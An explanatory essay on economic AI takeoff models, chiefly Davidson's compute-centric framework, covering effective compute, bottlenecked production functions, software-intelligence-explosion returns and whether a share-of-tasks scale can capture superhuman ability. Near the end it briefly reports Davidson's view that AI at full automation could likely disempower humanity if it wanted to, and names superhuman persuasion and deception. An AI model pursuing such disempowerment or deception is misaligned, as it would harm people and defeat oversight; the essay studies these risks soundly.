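# What economic takeoff models imply about AI capability after every task is automated

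## What do takeoff models measure, and what does 100 percent automation mean in them?

An economic takeoff model simulates how quickly artificial intelligence might go from doing a modest part of human work to doing all of it. It combines methods from growth economics, which studies how labour, capital and research combine to raise output, with an estimate of how much computation it takes to train an AI system of a given ability. These models measure ability as the percentage of human tasks that AI can do.

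The approach begins with Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published in June 2023 by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson extended Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation would suffice to train human-level AI, and then projected when developers could afford it. According to the history in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Davidson's main addition was to model the period before human-level AI, when AI does part of the world's work, including part of the work of improving AI. Readers can change the model's inputs on *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website by Epoch AI, the research group that wrote the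 model's code. Epoch later built its own model, *GATE* (2025), from similar parts.

### Effective compute

Everything in Davidson's model runs on effective compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer carries out, and its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A developer who wants more from a training run (the long computation that produces an AI system) can spend more money, buy chips that do more operations per dollar, or find algorithms that learn as much from fewer operations. Davidson multiplies these together:

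effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here is a multiplier for algorithmic efficiency, with the algorithms of 2020 set to 1. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on chips that deliver 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, and has algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020. The run uses 10²⁵ physical FLOP but counts as 10²⁶ effective FLOP, because a developer with 2020 algorithms would have needed that many to get the same system. For the next run, the developer doubles the budget, gets 2.5 times as many FLOP per dollar and doubles the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective FLOP grows by a factor of 2 × 2.5 × 2 = 10, to 10²⁷, which is an increase of one order of magnitude (OOM). Six OOMs would be a millionfold increase.

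Because the factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add. In an example from Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30 percent a year, and FLOP per dollar and software at 40 percent each. Effective compute therefore grows at 110 percent a year, or a little under half an OOM, and takes about 13 years to rise by six OOMs. The more recent *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold, investment in it grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to ten, or one OOM.

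The formula assumes that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that every later discovery only lowers that amount. Davidson lists this strong assumption among the framework's limitations. The scale could not properly represent an algorithm that did something no amount of compute could do with 2020 ideas. The formula also omits data and training environments, although developers need both.

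### Which tasks count, and what AI must do to pass

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. For example, the cognitive part of a plumber's job includes looking at a leak and deciding what to do about it, but not turning the wrench. Davidson defines tasks as the smallest units of work so that there is no need to ask whether AI can do half of one.

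Counting every task equally would make little sense, so he weights each one by the money people earned doing it in 2020:

weight of task T = pay that all people earn while doing T ÷ pay that all people earn

For example, an economy might have two workers, one who earns $80,000 and spends a quarter of her time proofreading, and one who earns $40,000 and spends half his time on it. Each earns $20,000 by proofreading. Proofreading therefore accounts for $40,000 of the $120,000 in total wages, so an AI that could only proofread would score 33 percent. The weights stay at their 2020 values, and the measure doesn't count tasks that people invent later.

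A task's weight counts towards the total only if AI can "readily" do the task. Davidson means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their routines to use the AI, and could finish both within a year if they made them a priority. The AI's running cost rarely affects whether a task counts. Davidson estimated that renting chips to match the human brain's operations cost about $10 an hour and would get cheaper, so an AI able to do a task would usually cost less than the person doing it.

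Performing a task is also different from automating it. AI can perform a task if a single copy can do it, but it can automate the task only if there are enough chips to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it now. If a system could perform half of all cognitive tasks, but the world had only enough computing power to run one copy, people would still do almost all of the work. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated that task only once it can produce more than a billion equally useful ones a day.

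The two milestones usually fall less than a year apart in Davidson's simulations, according to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy edition, because training a very capable system takes so much hardware that running copies of it is comparatively easy. With his best-guess inputs, there would be enough compute to run about ten trillion copies by the time anyone trained the first system able to do everything. If such a system took little compute to train, however, developers might have it well before they had enough chips to use it everywhere.

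So 100 percent automation means that AI could do all the cognitive tasks of 2020 within a year of organisations deciding to use it. The definition excludes physical labour and doesn't require anyone to have lost a job. Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast AI changes the economy. He trusts his forecasts of AI's abilities more, because regulation, caution and equipment shortages can all delay its economic effects.

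### From 20 to 100 percent

Davidson measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of all cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100 percent. He admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. With a lower threshold of 5 percent, a single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach it, and with a higher one of 50 percent, AI could already be transforming the world by then. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so 20 percent of that labour was worth about $10 trillion a year.

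The model then converts effective compute into the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In the best-guess scenario, a training run of 10³² effective FLOP yields AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and one of 10³⁶ yields AI that can perform all of them. This difference of four orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much effective compute, is called the effective FLOP gap. Davidson considers a gap of about one to about eight orders of magnitude plausible.

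That range is wide because the evidence is weak and conflicting. Davidson compared the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training compute differed about 300-fold, and guessed that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which makes it roughly five OOMs. Evidence from the board game Go points to a much smaller gap. The world's best player is about 2,800 Elo rating points above an intermediate amateur, and each doubling of training compute gave DeepMind's AlphaGo system 300 to 700 points, so four to nine doublings (one to three OOMs) cover the distance. Studies of human brain size also point to a small gap, about two OOMs, but this estimate relies on what Davidson calls heroic extrapolation.

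The low estimates share the weakness of treating ability as a single scale, when machines' abilities are uneven. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. If AI's strengths are similarly uneven, it may take over a fifth of human work long before it can do the rest, which would widen the gap. But businesses often struggle to hand over part of a job. If that difficulty is serious, AI will do little paid work until it is nearly good enough to do the whole job, which would narrow the gap. Davidson's estimate of four OOMs is a judgement that balances these considerations, and nobody has measured the gap.

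Davidson's rough calculation converts the gap into years by dividing it by the growth rate of effective compute. If only human investment drives progress, effective compute grows by about half an OOM a year, so four OOMs take eight years. A more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks gives 12 years. When that simulation also lets AI do a growing share of AI research, the time falls to five years. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he found plausible. The median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of runs at 0.8 years or less and a tenth at 12.5 or more.

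The drop from five years to about three comes mostly from different assumptions rather than a new mechanism. The typical gap in the random draws was smaller, at 3.3 OOMs, because the gap can't be large in a draw where full automation is easy. Some runs also assumed that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI was already speeding up its own development at the start of the measured period. When Davidson counted only tasks in AI research and chip design, the median time from 20 to 100 percent automation was 4.3 years. These figures include only runs that reached full automation by 2100. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly different median for the wider economy, 3.6 years, so the result is only precise enough to say "about three years."

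All of these estimates date from 2023, and some of their inputs have aged. Davidson assumed that the algorithms relevant to human-level AI double in efficiency every two and a half years, which he called conservative at the time. The threefold yearly gain in Genewein and colleagues is equivalent to a doubling about every eight months. At their overall rate of one OOM a year, a gap of four OOMs takes four years without any help from AI, half of Davidson's rough figure. His median date for the automation of all cognitive tasks was 2043. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a much earlier date, but only for AI research tasks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, names two key uncertainties behind such dates: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks automated. Both the size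 of the gap and the rate of progress across it therefore remain uncertain.

### AGI, superintelligence and the end of the scale

Davidson calls AI at the top of the scale artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. AGI could be a single system or many specialised AIs that together cover all the tasks, and he thinks the model suits the second reading better. He defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses humans at about 100 percent of cognitive tasks.

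Genewein and colleagues define AGI and superintelligence differently. Their AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than matching a professional on nearly all of them. Their superintelligence must outperform large organisations. At a minimum, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010, and it must also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten. They fix the date so that the standard doesn't rise as tools improve, since experts with better tools could otherwise build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem. A system that only reaches expert level across a broad set of tasks would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence, which is roughly where Davidson's AGI belongs.

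Davidson's model measures the weighted share of tasks that AI can readily do, and AGI in Davidson's sense is the point where that share reaches 100 percent. Each task counts as either doable or not, so an AI that does every task a thousand times better than a professional also scores 100 percent. The scale therefore can't represent superintelligence, by either definition. Davidson illustrates automation with Moravec's image of a rising tide that slowly floods a landscape of human skills, covering arithmetic early and science late. The percentage corresponds to the area under water, which stops growing once the whole landscape is flooded, even if the tide keeps rising.

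Some other quantities in the model keep growing, such as the number of AGIs that the available chips could run. But these measure how much work AI could do at a given standard. Davidson says the framework cannot predict, for example, when AI will become superhuman at persuasion.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defined takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson applied the term to an earlier period. He wrote that he focused mostly on the transition to AGI rather than its aftermath, because he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to start there. He discusses the aftermath briefly, and his best guess is that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. He still calls this interval strategically important, because it is the time people might have to adjust to somewhat superhuman AI before a massively superintelligent one exists. His general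 reasons for caring about speed apply especially strongly to such a short period. A fast transition leaves less time to respond to clear evidence of danger and to do safety research on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

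## What happens in the equations once the last task is automated?

Davidson's estimate of less than a year between AGI and superintelligence depends on what keeps growing in his Full Takeoff Model after AI can do 100% of tasks. The model is a simulation that advances in short time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts that into the percentage of tasks AI can do. This percentage determines how much research and production people and AIs do together, which in turn determines how good software and hardware will be at the next step. The simulation continues after AGI, with the percentage fixed at 100.

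### What a larger training run adds

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 10³⁶ effective FLOP is enough for every cognitive task, so a training run of 10³⁷ or 10⁴² gives the same result. He chooses the amounts needed for 20 percent and for 100 percent of tasks, then fills in the other percentages, all of them below 100, using a method he describes in the *Takeoff speeds report* as "pretty hacky."

The size of a training run affects research and production only through the share of tasks automated, which Davidson writes as f. Once f equals 1, a run ten times as large changes nothing. It doesn't improve the AIs' work, because the equations don't also use run size as a measure of how good each AI is. It doesn't add AI workers either, because their number depends on C, the computing power available for running AIs, measured in effective FLOP per second. Better algorithms, better chips and more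 money raise both C and the size of training runs, so the two tend to grow together, but after full automation only C has any effect.

Automating the last task removes one of the model's feedback loops. Until then, better software speeds up research in two ways. It makes the largest training run more effective, so that AI can do more kinds of research task, and it lets the same chips run more AIs on each task that AI can already do. After full automation, only the second effect continues to speed up research.

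The model gives AGIs some advantages over people. They don't sleep, they may think faster, and all of them can be copies of the best researcher. Davidson guesses that these advantages make an AGI about 60 times as productive as a person in research, but he treats this as a one-off gain that stays the same however large training runs become. The model also has an option that lets developers make up for a training run that is too small by giving the AI more time to think. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed critique of Davidson's work, objects that this option was switched off even though the results are so sensitive to it. Switching it on makes full automation happen earlier, but the share of tasks automated still can't exceed 100 percent.

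The reviewer also raised a problem with the list of tasks. Before AI can do everything people do, it will probably start doing kinds of cognitive work that people can't do at all, and the reviewer asked how hard it would be to include this new work in the equations. Davidson treats any new task as a new use of an old one.

Other growth models share much of this structure. Users of Epoch's *GATE* also set a requirement for full automation. Jones and Tonetti's model of automation in the US economy does assign machines a productivity at each task that can change over time. But it multiplies that productivity by the quantity of machines, so a machine that is twice as productive counts the same as two machines.

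Software and FLOP per dollar continue to improve after full automation, and both are already improving quickly by then. In Davidson's simulations, both take about three years to double ten years before full automation. One year before, the median doubling time is 0.2 years for software and 0.3 years for FLOP per dollar. Spending has less room to grow because Davidson caps the largest training run at about 1 percent of world output, after which its budget can grow only as fast as the economy. The simulations also start with effective compute growing only about 2.5-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later revision of the model's inputs, raises that to about 12-fold.

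### Output with and without capital

The simplest of the model's production functions, the formulas that turn inputs into output, is the one for software research. If people do all the work, the amount of research done in a year is proportional to the number of researchers, L. If AIs do all of it, the amount is proportional to C. For the period in between, the *Takeoff speeds report* combines the two:

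research done = L^(1 − f) × C^f

When f is 0 this reduces to L, and when f is 1 it reduces to C. Economists call a formula of this kind, in which inputs multiply together and each has an exponent equal to its share of the tasks, a Cobb–Douglas function. For the whole economy Davidson adds capital, K, meaning machines and equipment, which does a fixed share a of all tasks:

output = K^a × L^((1 − a)(1 − f)) × C^((1 − a)f)

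He sets a at 0.5 for the economy and 0.3 for hardware research. At full automation, the exponent on L becomes zero, so human labour drops out and the formula simplifies to K^a × C^(1 − a).

If labour were the only input, a would be zero and output would equal C, so twice as many AIs would produce twice as much. Just before full automation, by contrast, the remaining human tasks still hold output back. If AI does half of all tasks and people move to the other half, output at least doubles, because everyone now concentrates on half as many tasks. But with Davidson's best guess for how much unautomated tasks slow the rest, even an unlimited number of AIs could raise output only eightfold. The limit in his formula is 1/(1 − f)³, where f is the share of tasks that AI does. It is 64 when AI does three quarters of tasks, 1,000 at 90 percent and a million at 99 percent, and there is no limit at 100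 percent.

In Davidson's model, capital still limits output after the last task is automated, because he assumes that neither people nor AIs can do the tasks he assigns to machines and equipment. For example, a building firm with only one crane would still be limited by that crane, even if it had a million brilliant planners.

The Cobb–Douglas formula understates this problem. With a at 0.5, a hundred times as many AIs produce ten times as much from the same machines, and output can rise forever. Davidson uses that version to explain the model, but the simulation itself runs on CES functions (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution). These include the substitution parameter ρ, a number saying how well one input can replace another, with lower values meaning tighter bottlenecks. A simplified CES formula for an economy after full automation is:

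output = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Let K, C and output all start at 1, and let only C grow. If ρ is negative, C^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ). If a = 0.5 and ρ has Davidson's value for bottlenecks between tasks, −0.5, the ceiling is four times the starting output.

| AI labour, compared with the start | Output under Cobb–Douglas | Output under CES |
|---|---|---|
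| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 3.8 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 3.99 times |

Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would multiply GDP by about 6 and hardware research by about 100. A footnote in the full-length report gives about 4 for GDP, the same as the ceiling in the table. Lowering capital's share from 0.5 to 0.4 raises that ceiling to about 6, so the difference between his two GDP figures means little. Hardware research has a higher ceiling partly because capital's share is smaller. In the simplified formula, though, a share of 0.3 with the same ρ gives only 11, so a ceiling of 100 also requires a weaker bottleneck, with ρ at about −0.26. The 100 refers to research done per year, and factories would still have to make the resulting chips.

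These ceilings apply only while the stock of machines stays the same. If capital and AI labour both grow tenfold, so does output, and people or AIs can use the extra output to build more machines. According to Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note*, this feedback makes a large takeoff possible in principle. The size of the takeoff also depends on how much of its output society invests, how fast machines wear out, and whether land, energy or materials run short.

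### What GDP can reveal about capability

In the CES column, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase in AI labour raises output by about 6 percent. Anyone following only the economic statistics could miss that increase in AI labour. In a similar example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, going from 100 billion to 1 trillion AGIs raises GDP by much less than a factor of two. Slow growth after full automation would therefore be poor evidence that AI had stopped improving, because a shortage of machines would also slow growth.

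Fast growth is more informative, but mostly about the period before full automation. Davidson expects GDP to grow steadily or slowly without advanced AI or a comparable breakthrough, so a sudden acceleration with no other explanation would be good evidence that AI was doing a lot of work, though it wouldn't show how much. If effective compute grows at 100 percent a year, the Cobb–Douglas formula implies that AI adds more than 30 percentage points to annual growth once it has automated 60 percent of cognitive tasks. In the CES version, bottlenecks mean that AI must automate a somewhat larger share of tasks to have the same effect. Even so, an economy could grow at an unprecedented rate before AI could do all human tasks, let alone do them better than people.

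GDP in the model also leaves out most inventions. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given inputs, follows a path that Davidson sets in advance. AI research improves only chips and algorithms, so an AI that found a cheaper way to make steel would not raise GDP in the simulation. Davidson left general research out partly because he expected its economic effects to be smaller at first than those of AIs producing goods and services directly. This simplification is reasonable for the years before AGI but less so afterwards, when new technology might be superhuman AI's main contribution.

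To track ability when machines limit GDP, Davidson also calculates "cognitive output," the number of remote human workers needed to add the same value as all people and AIs together. At full automation this equals C, in suitable units, and it keeps rising after GDP levels off. But like the number of AGIs, it measures the amount of work, not how good each AI is. Davidson concedes that such measures are harder to observe than GDP and might turn out to be "made-up concepts" from a growth model.

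### The software loop on a fixed stock of chips

AI labour can grow after full automation even if nobody makes another chip. Better software lets the existing chips run more AIs, and the additional AIs do more software research. Whether this growth speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to software research (r), defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

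Let S be software efficiency and X all the research done so far, with both starting at 1. Then:

S = X^r

For S to double, X must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. But there are also twice as many AIs to do the research, since the chips are the same and the software is twice as efficient. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives:

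next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

For example, if r is 1.25, each doubling takes 1.74 times as much research as the last. Twice as many AIs do that research, so it takes 0.87 times as long and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes twice as much research but the same amount of time. The table shows the results when the first doubling takes one month.

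| r | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 3 OOMs) | Time for twenty doublings (about 6 OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 25 months | 164 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 9 days | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |

Growing by three orders of magnitude takes about four times as long at the lowest value of r in the table as at the highest. Growing by six takes nearly 14 years at the lowest value, which is more than 20 times as long as at the highest.

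Davidson estimates that the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI would take about a month. He assumed that 20,000 good researchers were doubling efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling, and that by the time of AGI a doubling would take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. If developers trained AGI with 10³² effective FLOP over four months and then used a tenth of that computing power for software research, they could run about 100 million AGIs. Dividing the work evenly among them gives about two weeks, less than Davidson's estimate of a month. If training AGI took 10³⁶ FLOP instead, developers would have far more computing power left over, and the first doubling would be much faster. Davidson advises against trusting the exact numbers, which also leave out the time it takes to run experiments.

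He based his best guess for r, 1.25, on an estimate of research spending that he called shaky and a deliberately cautious estimate of software progress. A footnote in the full-length report gives 2.5 as the value suggested by historical data, at which ten doublings would take 2.9 months. He expected r to fall as research got harder, but still thought progress would more likely than not accelerate after AGI. He called this a software singularity, also known as a software intelligence explosion.

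The threshold at 1 doesn't depend on measuring progress in doublings. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* starts from a general equation in which an AI's rate of improvement is proportional to its intelligence raised to some power. A power below 1 gives slower-than-exponential growth, a power of 1 gives exponential growth, and a power above 1 gives a singularity. If software efficiency takes the place of intelligence in this equation, the loop above has a power of 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 exactly when r is.

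Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number may not double the research done. If doubling the number of AIs multiplies research by only 2^λ, where λ is below 1, progress accelerates only when r × λ is above 1. Davidson argues that this hardly changes the conclusion, because past data on researchers and software progress determine r × λ rather than r alone, so assuming more duplication means inferring a higher r.

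In the full model, the stock of chips grows too. Hardware research can accelerate itself in the same way if (1 − a) × r is above 1, where r is now the return to hardware research. Davidson estimates a at 0.3 and r at about 5, which gives 3.5, but the time needed to manufacture new chips would slow the process. Software and hardware together can also accelerate when neither would alone.

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thinks that even multiplying algorithmic progress by computing power understates progress, because better algorithms may gain more from additional compute than worse ones. The main evidence is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older neural network design, grew with compute. If that pattern held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, multiplication would understate the gain from this one design change by a factor of about 150.

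### Why software does not become infinite

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that an endless series of them adds up to a finite period. If r is 1.25 and the first doubling takes one month, software efficiency reaches infinity after 7.7 months. This happens because the calculation applies the same r forever. No real system could reach infinite efficiency, and Davidson doesn't predict it. He expects returns to worsen well before that point, until r falls below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* also predicts that returns will fall as software approaches the theoretical limit of what its hardware can do. If today's systems are far from that limit, though, high returns could last for some time.

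The formula also assumes that developers can use every improvement immediately. In the example with r at 1.25, the thirtieth doubling takes about 13 hours. In that time, AIs would have to discover the improvement, build it into new systems and start using those systems for research, yet training runs can last months. As the reviewer points out, growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the delay between discovering an improvement and using it shrinks to zero. Any fixed delay rules this out, although growth could still be very fast. Research might also have to wait for experiments on scarce chips. The evidence about how much this matters is weak, according to *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor*, and the main estimate in the debate comes from manufacturing plants.

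Acceleration is gradual even before any of these limits applies. When r is 1.25, each doubling takes only 13 percent less time than the last, and r would have to be infinitely large for each to take half as long. The speed of progress therefore depends mostly on how long the first doubling takes. The total improvement in software depends on how many doublings happen before r falls below 1, and the equations don't determine that number. Forecasts of total growth therefore vary widely. In most of METR's simulations, AI efficiency rises between a thousandfold and ten-millionfold by 2035.

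## Can a share of human tasks represent superhuman capability?

Davidson's score is the share of the work people did in 2020 that an AI system can do, so it excludes any other work and can't exceed 100 percent. Two systems that can do all of that work get the same score, even if one is far more capable. For example, one system might write research papers as good as an ordinary professional's, while another writes papers that no person could have written. Both can write a research paper, so both get full credit for that task.

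This would be a fault in the whole model, and not just in its percentage, only if the difference between the two systems appeared nowhere else in the equations. But Davidson also tracks how many AIs the available chips can run, and that number has no upper limit. If one superhuman AI does the work of 50 ordinary ones, a modeller could count it as 50 AIs. Most of the dispute is about whether it makes sense to convert quality into quantity this way.

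Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI and later led the AI Futures Project, raised the problem in an online exchange with the software entrepreneur Steve Newman. Kokotajlo suspected that Davidson's model significantly underestimates the speed of progress after AGI because it might treat everything above AGI as merely 100 percent automation, though he said he would have to reread the model to be sure. He thought research done entirely by superintelligent systems would go much faster than research done entirely by AGIs, even though both count as 100 percent automation. Newman thought he remembered Davidson treating extra intelligence as a speed boost, but he wasn't sure either. He agreed that the model might underestimate progress if each doubling in algorithms or chips only meant twice as many AGIs per dollar, because one AI with an IQ of 300 might be worth a very large number of AIs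 with an IQ of 150.

Both men left open whether Newman's doubt applies. It does, because in Davidson's equations, better software after full automation increases the number of AIs without making each one better.

Kokotajlo also argued that quality matters enormously in science, where the greatest geniuses seem to accomplish more in a year than a scientist at the 90th percentile does in a lifetime. This is an impression rather than a measurement. If it is right, and a career lasts 40 years, one genius is worth more than 40 very good scientists. A modeller could account for this by multiplying the number of AIs by 40. Progress after AGI would then be faster than Davidson projected, but the framework would still work. The framework has a much more serious problem if, for some work, no number of less capable workers can match a more capable one.

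### Counting better AI as more labour

Growth economists usually measure research labour in efficiency units, so a researcher who is ten times as productive as another counts as ten people. This is reasonable when total output is the sum of what each researcher produces. For example, if one AI checks 1,000 lines of code an hour and another checks 2,000 equally well, two copies of the slower AI can replace one copy of the faster.

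In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) of the research organisation GovAI applies the same reasoning to human researchers. If research labour is a single total, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. He points out that the standard model implies the same about AI, since enough copies of a weak system could always replace a strong one.

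A formula from two METR researchers, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), can be used to work through such a case. Their paper, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compares research to picking apples with the help of a robot. The robot is fast and cheap but can reach only the low apples, and buying more robots of the same height doesn't help with the high ones. The paper compares people with AI agents, but the mathematics applies equally well to two kinds of researcher.

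Suppose that a problem consists of 100 possible discoveries, and that anyone who makes 90 of them has solved it. Average researchers can make 70. The other 30 depend on ideas that no average researcher would ever have. An exceptional researcher can make all 100. In a year of work, a researcher of either kind makes about a tenth of the remaining discoveries within his or her reach. After x years of work, the totals are:

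average researchers: 70 × (1 − e^(−0.1x))

exceptional researcher: 100 × (1 − e^(−0.1x))

| Years of work by the exceptional researcher | Discoveries made | Years of average researchers' work for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 39 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 63 | 23 |
| 12 | 69.9 | 64 |
| 13 | 73 | No amount is enough |

The exceptional researcher solves the problem after 23 years. A million average researchers would quickly make nearly all of the 70 discoveries within their reach and then get no further. Yet a comparison after one year would suggest that two average researchers could easily replace the exceptional one. By the twelfth year it would take more than five, and from the thirteenth no number of them would be enough. A conversion rate that fits early data can therefore fail completely later.

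Cunningham and Shetty found signs of this pattern in the AI agents of March 2026. On their "very loose" reading of the evidence, an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a professional would in a week to a month, but running it twice didn't produce twice the improvement. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents made faster progress than human experts at first and then levelled off sooner. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 percent. AI systems contributed two improvements, which used standard programming techniques and cut the time by about 1 percent each.

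Their formula also shows how spending should change when agents can't make every discovery. Suppose that agents can make only 70 of the 100 discoveries, but make them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. A laboratory should spend the equivalent of about three years of a researcher's salary on agents, then switch to people, even though agents are still far cheaper per attempt. This is evidence that more copies of one system don't substitute for a better system. It isn't evidence of a permanent limit on AI, because each new generation of agents can make harder discoveries.

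The weak point of the worked example is its fixed ceiling of 70. Cunningham and Shetty leave out that one discovery can bring others within reach. Ordinary scientists build instruments, write textbooks and correct one another's mistakes, so a large group might eventually make discoveries that seemed beyond all its members. The first-year students would also learn, but if they came to do Radford's work by becoming as good as Radford, that would be a gain in quality. Nobody has measured how fixed such ceilings are in AI research, and if they can be raised, enough labour might get past many of them.

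### Where total output is enough

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether AIs are brilliant or just very numerous. Davidson's framework can predict when AI could add $10 trillion a year to GDP or automate 30 percent of research and development, and when its cognitive output would exceed that of 10 billion people. These are all questions about totals. A finance ministry estimating how much tax revenue will come from wages also has little need to distinguish brilliant AIs from numerous ones.

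Some questions about danger also don't need a scale that extends past 100 percent automation. Davidson thinks that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely also disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. If he is right, people who want to know how long they have to prepare should look at the years before 100 percent automation.

A sufficiently large number of AGIs might qualify as a superintelligence. Kokotajlo said he would use the word for a million copies of a system that exactly matched the best human at everything, thought 100 times as fast and shared its memories. Genewein and colleagues' standard is also an amount of human work. If their tens of thousands of experts number 30,000, ten years on a problem comes to 300,000 years of work. Kokotajlo's million copies would do 100 million years of work in a year, so they would match the experts' total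 in about a day. This calculation is far too optimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that the copies can divide the problem among themselves and never have to wait for an experiment. But it shows that a model with no measure of quality can still describe something that deserves to be called superintelligent.

Totals are misleading when the result depends on the best single attempt. For example, a million failed proofs don't add up to a proof. The abilities that Davidson says his framework can't predict, such as superhuman persuasion and deception, also depend on the best attempt.

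### Tadepalli's two measures of progress

Tadepalli responded to the Radford example by splitting AI progress into two parts. In his model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. He holds the number of human researchers, L, and the stock of chips fixed. Effective compute, X, is chips multiplied by efficiency, measured in researcher-equivalents. If X is 9,000, the AIs supply as much labour as 9,000 people. X includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not those that train new models.

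The tasks in this model complement one another, with a substitution parameter of about −0.64. Extra AI labour on some tasks is therefore a poor replacement for labour on the rest, and no number of AIs can do a task that is beyond them. If α is the share of tasks that AI can do, research capacity has two upper limits:

research capacity ≤ L + X

research capacity ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)^2.56

The second limit has the same form as the one in Davidson's model, where the exponent is 3. For a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and an X of 9,000, Tadepalli's full formula gives a research capacity of 1,700 researchers when AI can do 20 percent of tasks, 4,200 at 50 percent and 10,000 at 90 percent. Beyond 90 percent, more capability has no effect, because the laboratory has only 1,000 people and the equivalent of 9,000 more to assign to tasks. To go higher, it needs more efficient AI. But efficiency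 has little effect if capability stays low. With half the tasks automated, even unlimited effective compute could raise capacity only to 5,900.

A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. Tadepalli calculates a return for each. Efficiency returns are the r of earlier models, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the limit imposed by the remaining human tasks doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1.

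His main evidence on efficiency is the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. He combined it with three estimates based on training and got continuous efficiency growth of 92 percent a year. Research staff at leading laboratories grew at 86 percent a year, and dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

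The estimate for capability takes more steps, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, which is continuous growth of 193 percent a year. He attributed 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to additional compute. To convert longer horizons into a share of research work, he looked at how long people took on 96 of METR's tasks. The distribution suggested that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do until then. In his formula:

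capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86)

Here 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks become rare, and 0.39 reflects how strongly the remaining human tasks hold research back. These rounded inputs give about 3.5, and Tadepalli reports 3.45. At his central estimates, doubling all the research done so far makes AI 2.1 times as efficient and raises the limit from human tasks about 11-fold. Progress slows down unless both at least double, and efficiency only slightly more than doubles.

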